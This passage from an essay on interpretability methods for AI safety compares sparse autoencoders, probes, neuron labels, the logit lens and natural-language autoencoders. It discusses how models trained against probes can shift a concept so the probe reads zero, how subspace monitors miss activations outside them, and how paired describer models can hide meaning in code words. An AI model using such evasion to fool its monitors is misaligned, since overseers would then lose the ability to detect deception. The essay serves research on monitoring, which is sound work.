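Attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks such as lie detection have generally failed to beat simpler methods, as Astral Codex Ten also notes. Nanda's team reduced its work on SAEs, and later in 2025 it set out what it called a pragmatic approach, which meant starting with a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on a stand-in for the real task. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective, though he wants a portfolio of methods. Balsam says that probe-based guardrails are already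 standard at frontier companies.

Two replies to the negative result seem right. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for, while the disappointing tests used them to detect concepts researchers had already defined. A probe for harmful intent, for example, has to be trained on examples of harmful intent. Neuron labels have the same potential advantage over probes, since a researcher can read through them without choosing a concept beforehand. Leo Gao defended the ambitious aim of fully understanding a network and thought claims that it had failed were exaggerated. Even a probe that works perfectly does not explain the underlying mechanism.

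DeepMind's test did not include individual MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how well they would have done. But it sets a standard that neuron-level work has rarely had to meet. If someone proposes a neuron as a monitor for deception, the relevant baseline is a probe trained on the same data, since a random or unlabelled neuron is too easy to beat.

Probes have their own weaknesses. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, points out that a probe may read information that plays no part in what the model does. Naseem also reports that probes for false statements are reasonably accurate but have trouble with sophisticated deception and with models trained to evade them. In the three-neuron example, training that penalised the cat direction could move the concept to (0, 0.87, 0), where the probe would read zero. The penalty would seem to have worked,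 but the model would still use the concept.

How often this happens is unclear. Balsam reports that models trained against probes evaded them in some experiments but not in others, and he suspects that long reinforcement learning is riskier than gentler methods. He rejects a blanket ban on training against probes because he sees no way to align a model without shaping how it learns. Neuron labels would not protect against evasion, because training can change what a neuron responds to, just as it can move a direction, and the label in the database would then be out of date.

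### Reading activations as text

Other methods try to make a whole set of activations readable without interpreting individual units. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a score for every possible next token. If "Texas" scores highly at a middle layer while the model processes a question about Dallas, the model may be using Texas as an intermediate step. The method's output is limited to single tokens, and it assumes that middle layers use roughly the same directions as the last layer.

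A natural language autoencoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it is more flexible because its intermediate description is ordinary text. One language model describes a set of activations, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. A description such as "a user is asking about driving after drinking, and the answer seems to depend on who drank least" could capture a relationship that no list of active neurons would make obvious.

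But accurate rebuilding does not prove that the description is true. Suppose the writing model always adds the word "harbour" when the activations contain a certain pattern, and the rebuilding model learns what "harbour" stands for. The pair will score well, but a person who reads the description will wrongly think the activations are about harbours. The writer could also add plausible details that the rebuilding model ignores, since these don't lower the score. The description is therefore a hypothesis about the activations, and it needs the same tests as a neuron label. Researchers can change the part of the activations that supposedly carries a claim and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

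Asking the model about itself would be simpler still. Cognitive Revolution mentions experiments by Cameron Berg in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations. The models apparently could not tell whether anything had been inserted, yet could accurately identify the concept. A model could correctly report what its activations contain and still not help detect tampering. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat validating such self-reports as a separate topic.

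In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues proposed the J-space, a subspace of a model's activations. Monitoring it would mean following many directions at once. Balsam accepts a weak version of the claims for it. He rejects the strong version because models use all kinds of circuitry, and he doubts that any simple subspace gives a complete account of a model.

The geometry explains his doubt. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 4) and a monitor reads only the subspace made of the first two coordinates. It reads (3, 1), and would read the same if the third coordinate were 0 or 400. This does not matter if later layers ignore the third coordinate, but if they use it, two states that lead to different behaviour can give the same reading. One could search for such cases by changing only what lies outside the subspace and checking whether the output changes. Each change that affected the output would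 reveal something the monitor misses.

A full list of neuron activations would not have this blind spot within the MLPs, but nobody can read millions of numbers per token. Any shorter version could again leave out what matters.

### Finding faults and ruling them out

Neuron-level work is most clearly useful for generating hypotheses. A database of labels costs little compared with the model it describes, and errors in it are tolerable if experiments then check the hypotheses. Suppose an auditor searches the labels for anything related to concealing information, and experiments confirm only one suspicion in twenty. At $23–46 per experiment, each confirmed finding would cost $460–920, which a developer could easily afford. However, the auditor would not know how many relevant neurons the search missed because their labels didn't mention concealment.

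Neuron-level work can also sometimes find the cause of a known fault, as with the drink-driving neuron. The neuron circuits for grammar and for state capitals show that attribution can narrow a large model down to a few hundred candidates. Success is easy to recognise because correcting the cause removes the fault. The correction still needs testing on other prompts, since a neuron may have other uses and a backup may behave differently elsewhere.

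Neurons can also help researchers check other tools. If a probe reads the residual stream along a direction d, then, leaving out the rescaling steps, its score is a sum of contributions from the embedding, the attention blocks and the neurons. Neuron i contributes

a_i × (d · w_out,i)

where a_i is its activation and w_out,i its output vector. Imagine a probe for evaluation awareness that reports recognition when the score passes 3, and that gives 6 on a typical test. If 4 of those 6 points come from neurons that respond to numbered answer options, the probe is largely detecting a format. On a test without numbered options it would score 2 and report nothing, whether or not the model recognised the test. The labels of a few strongly contributing neurons would reveal the problem, and an experimenter could confirm it by removing the numbers from the prompts.

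Certifying that a harmful mechanism is absent is different, because the search might have missed something. Nobody has shown how to do it for a large model with neurons or with any of the alternatives above, and worst-case proofs still cover only small networks. Barez and colleagues find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks. A database in which 96–98% of poles have a plausible label could easily produce such confidence.

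Developers could at least measure how often their audits fail by extending the hidden-objective exercise. If auditors found all of 300 planted faults, a miss rate above 1% would be implausible for faults of that kind. That result would be far stronger than any so far, but it would still be a statistical claim about planted faults. A mechanism that training had shaped to escape notice might have little in common with them.

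Any such result would also apply only to the weights the auditors examined. Balsam thinks monitoring could be enough only if a model's weights stay fixed after release. If models keep learning while in use, a neuron can take on new roles soon after someone labels it, and he thinks developers would then have to rely on controlling the training.
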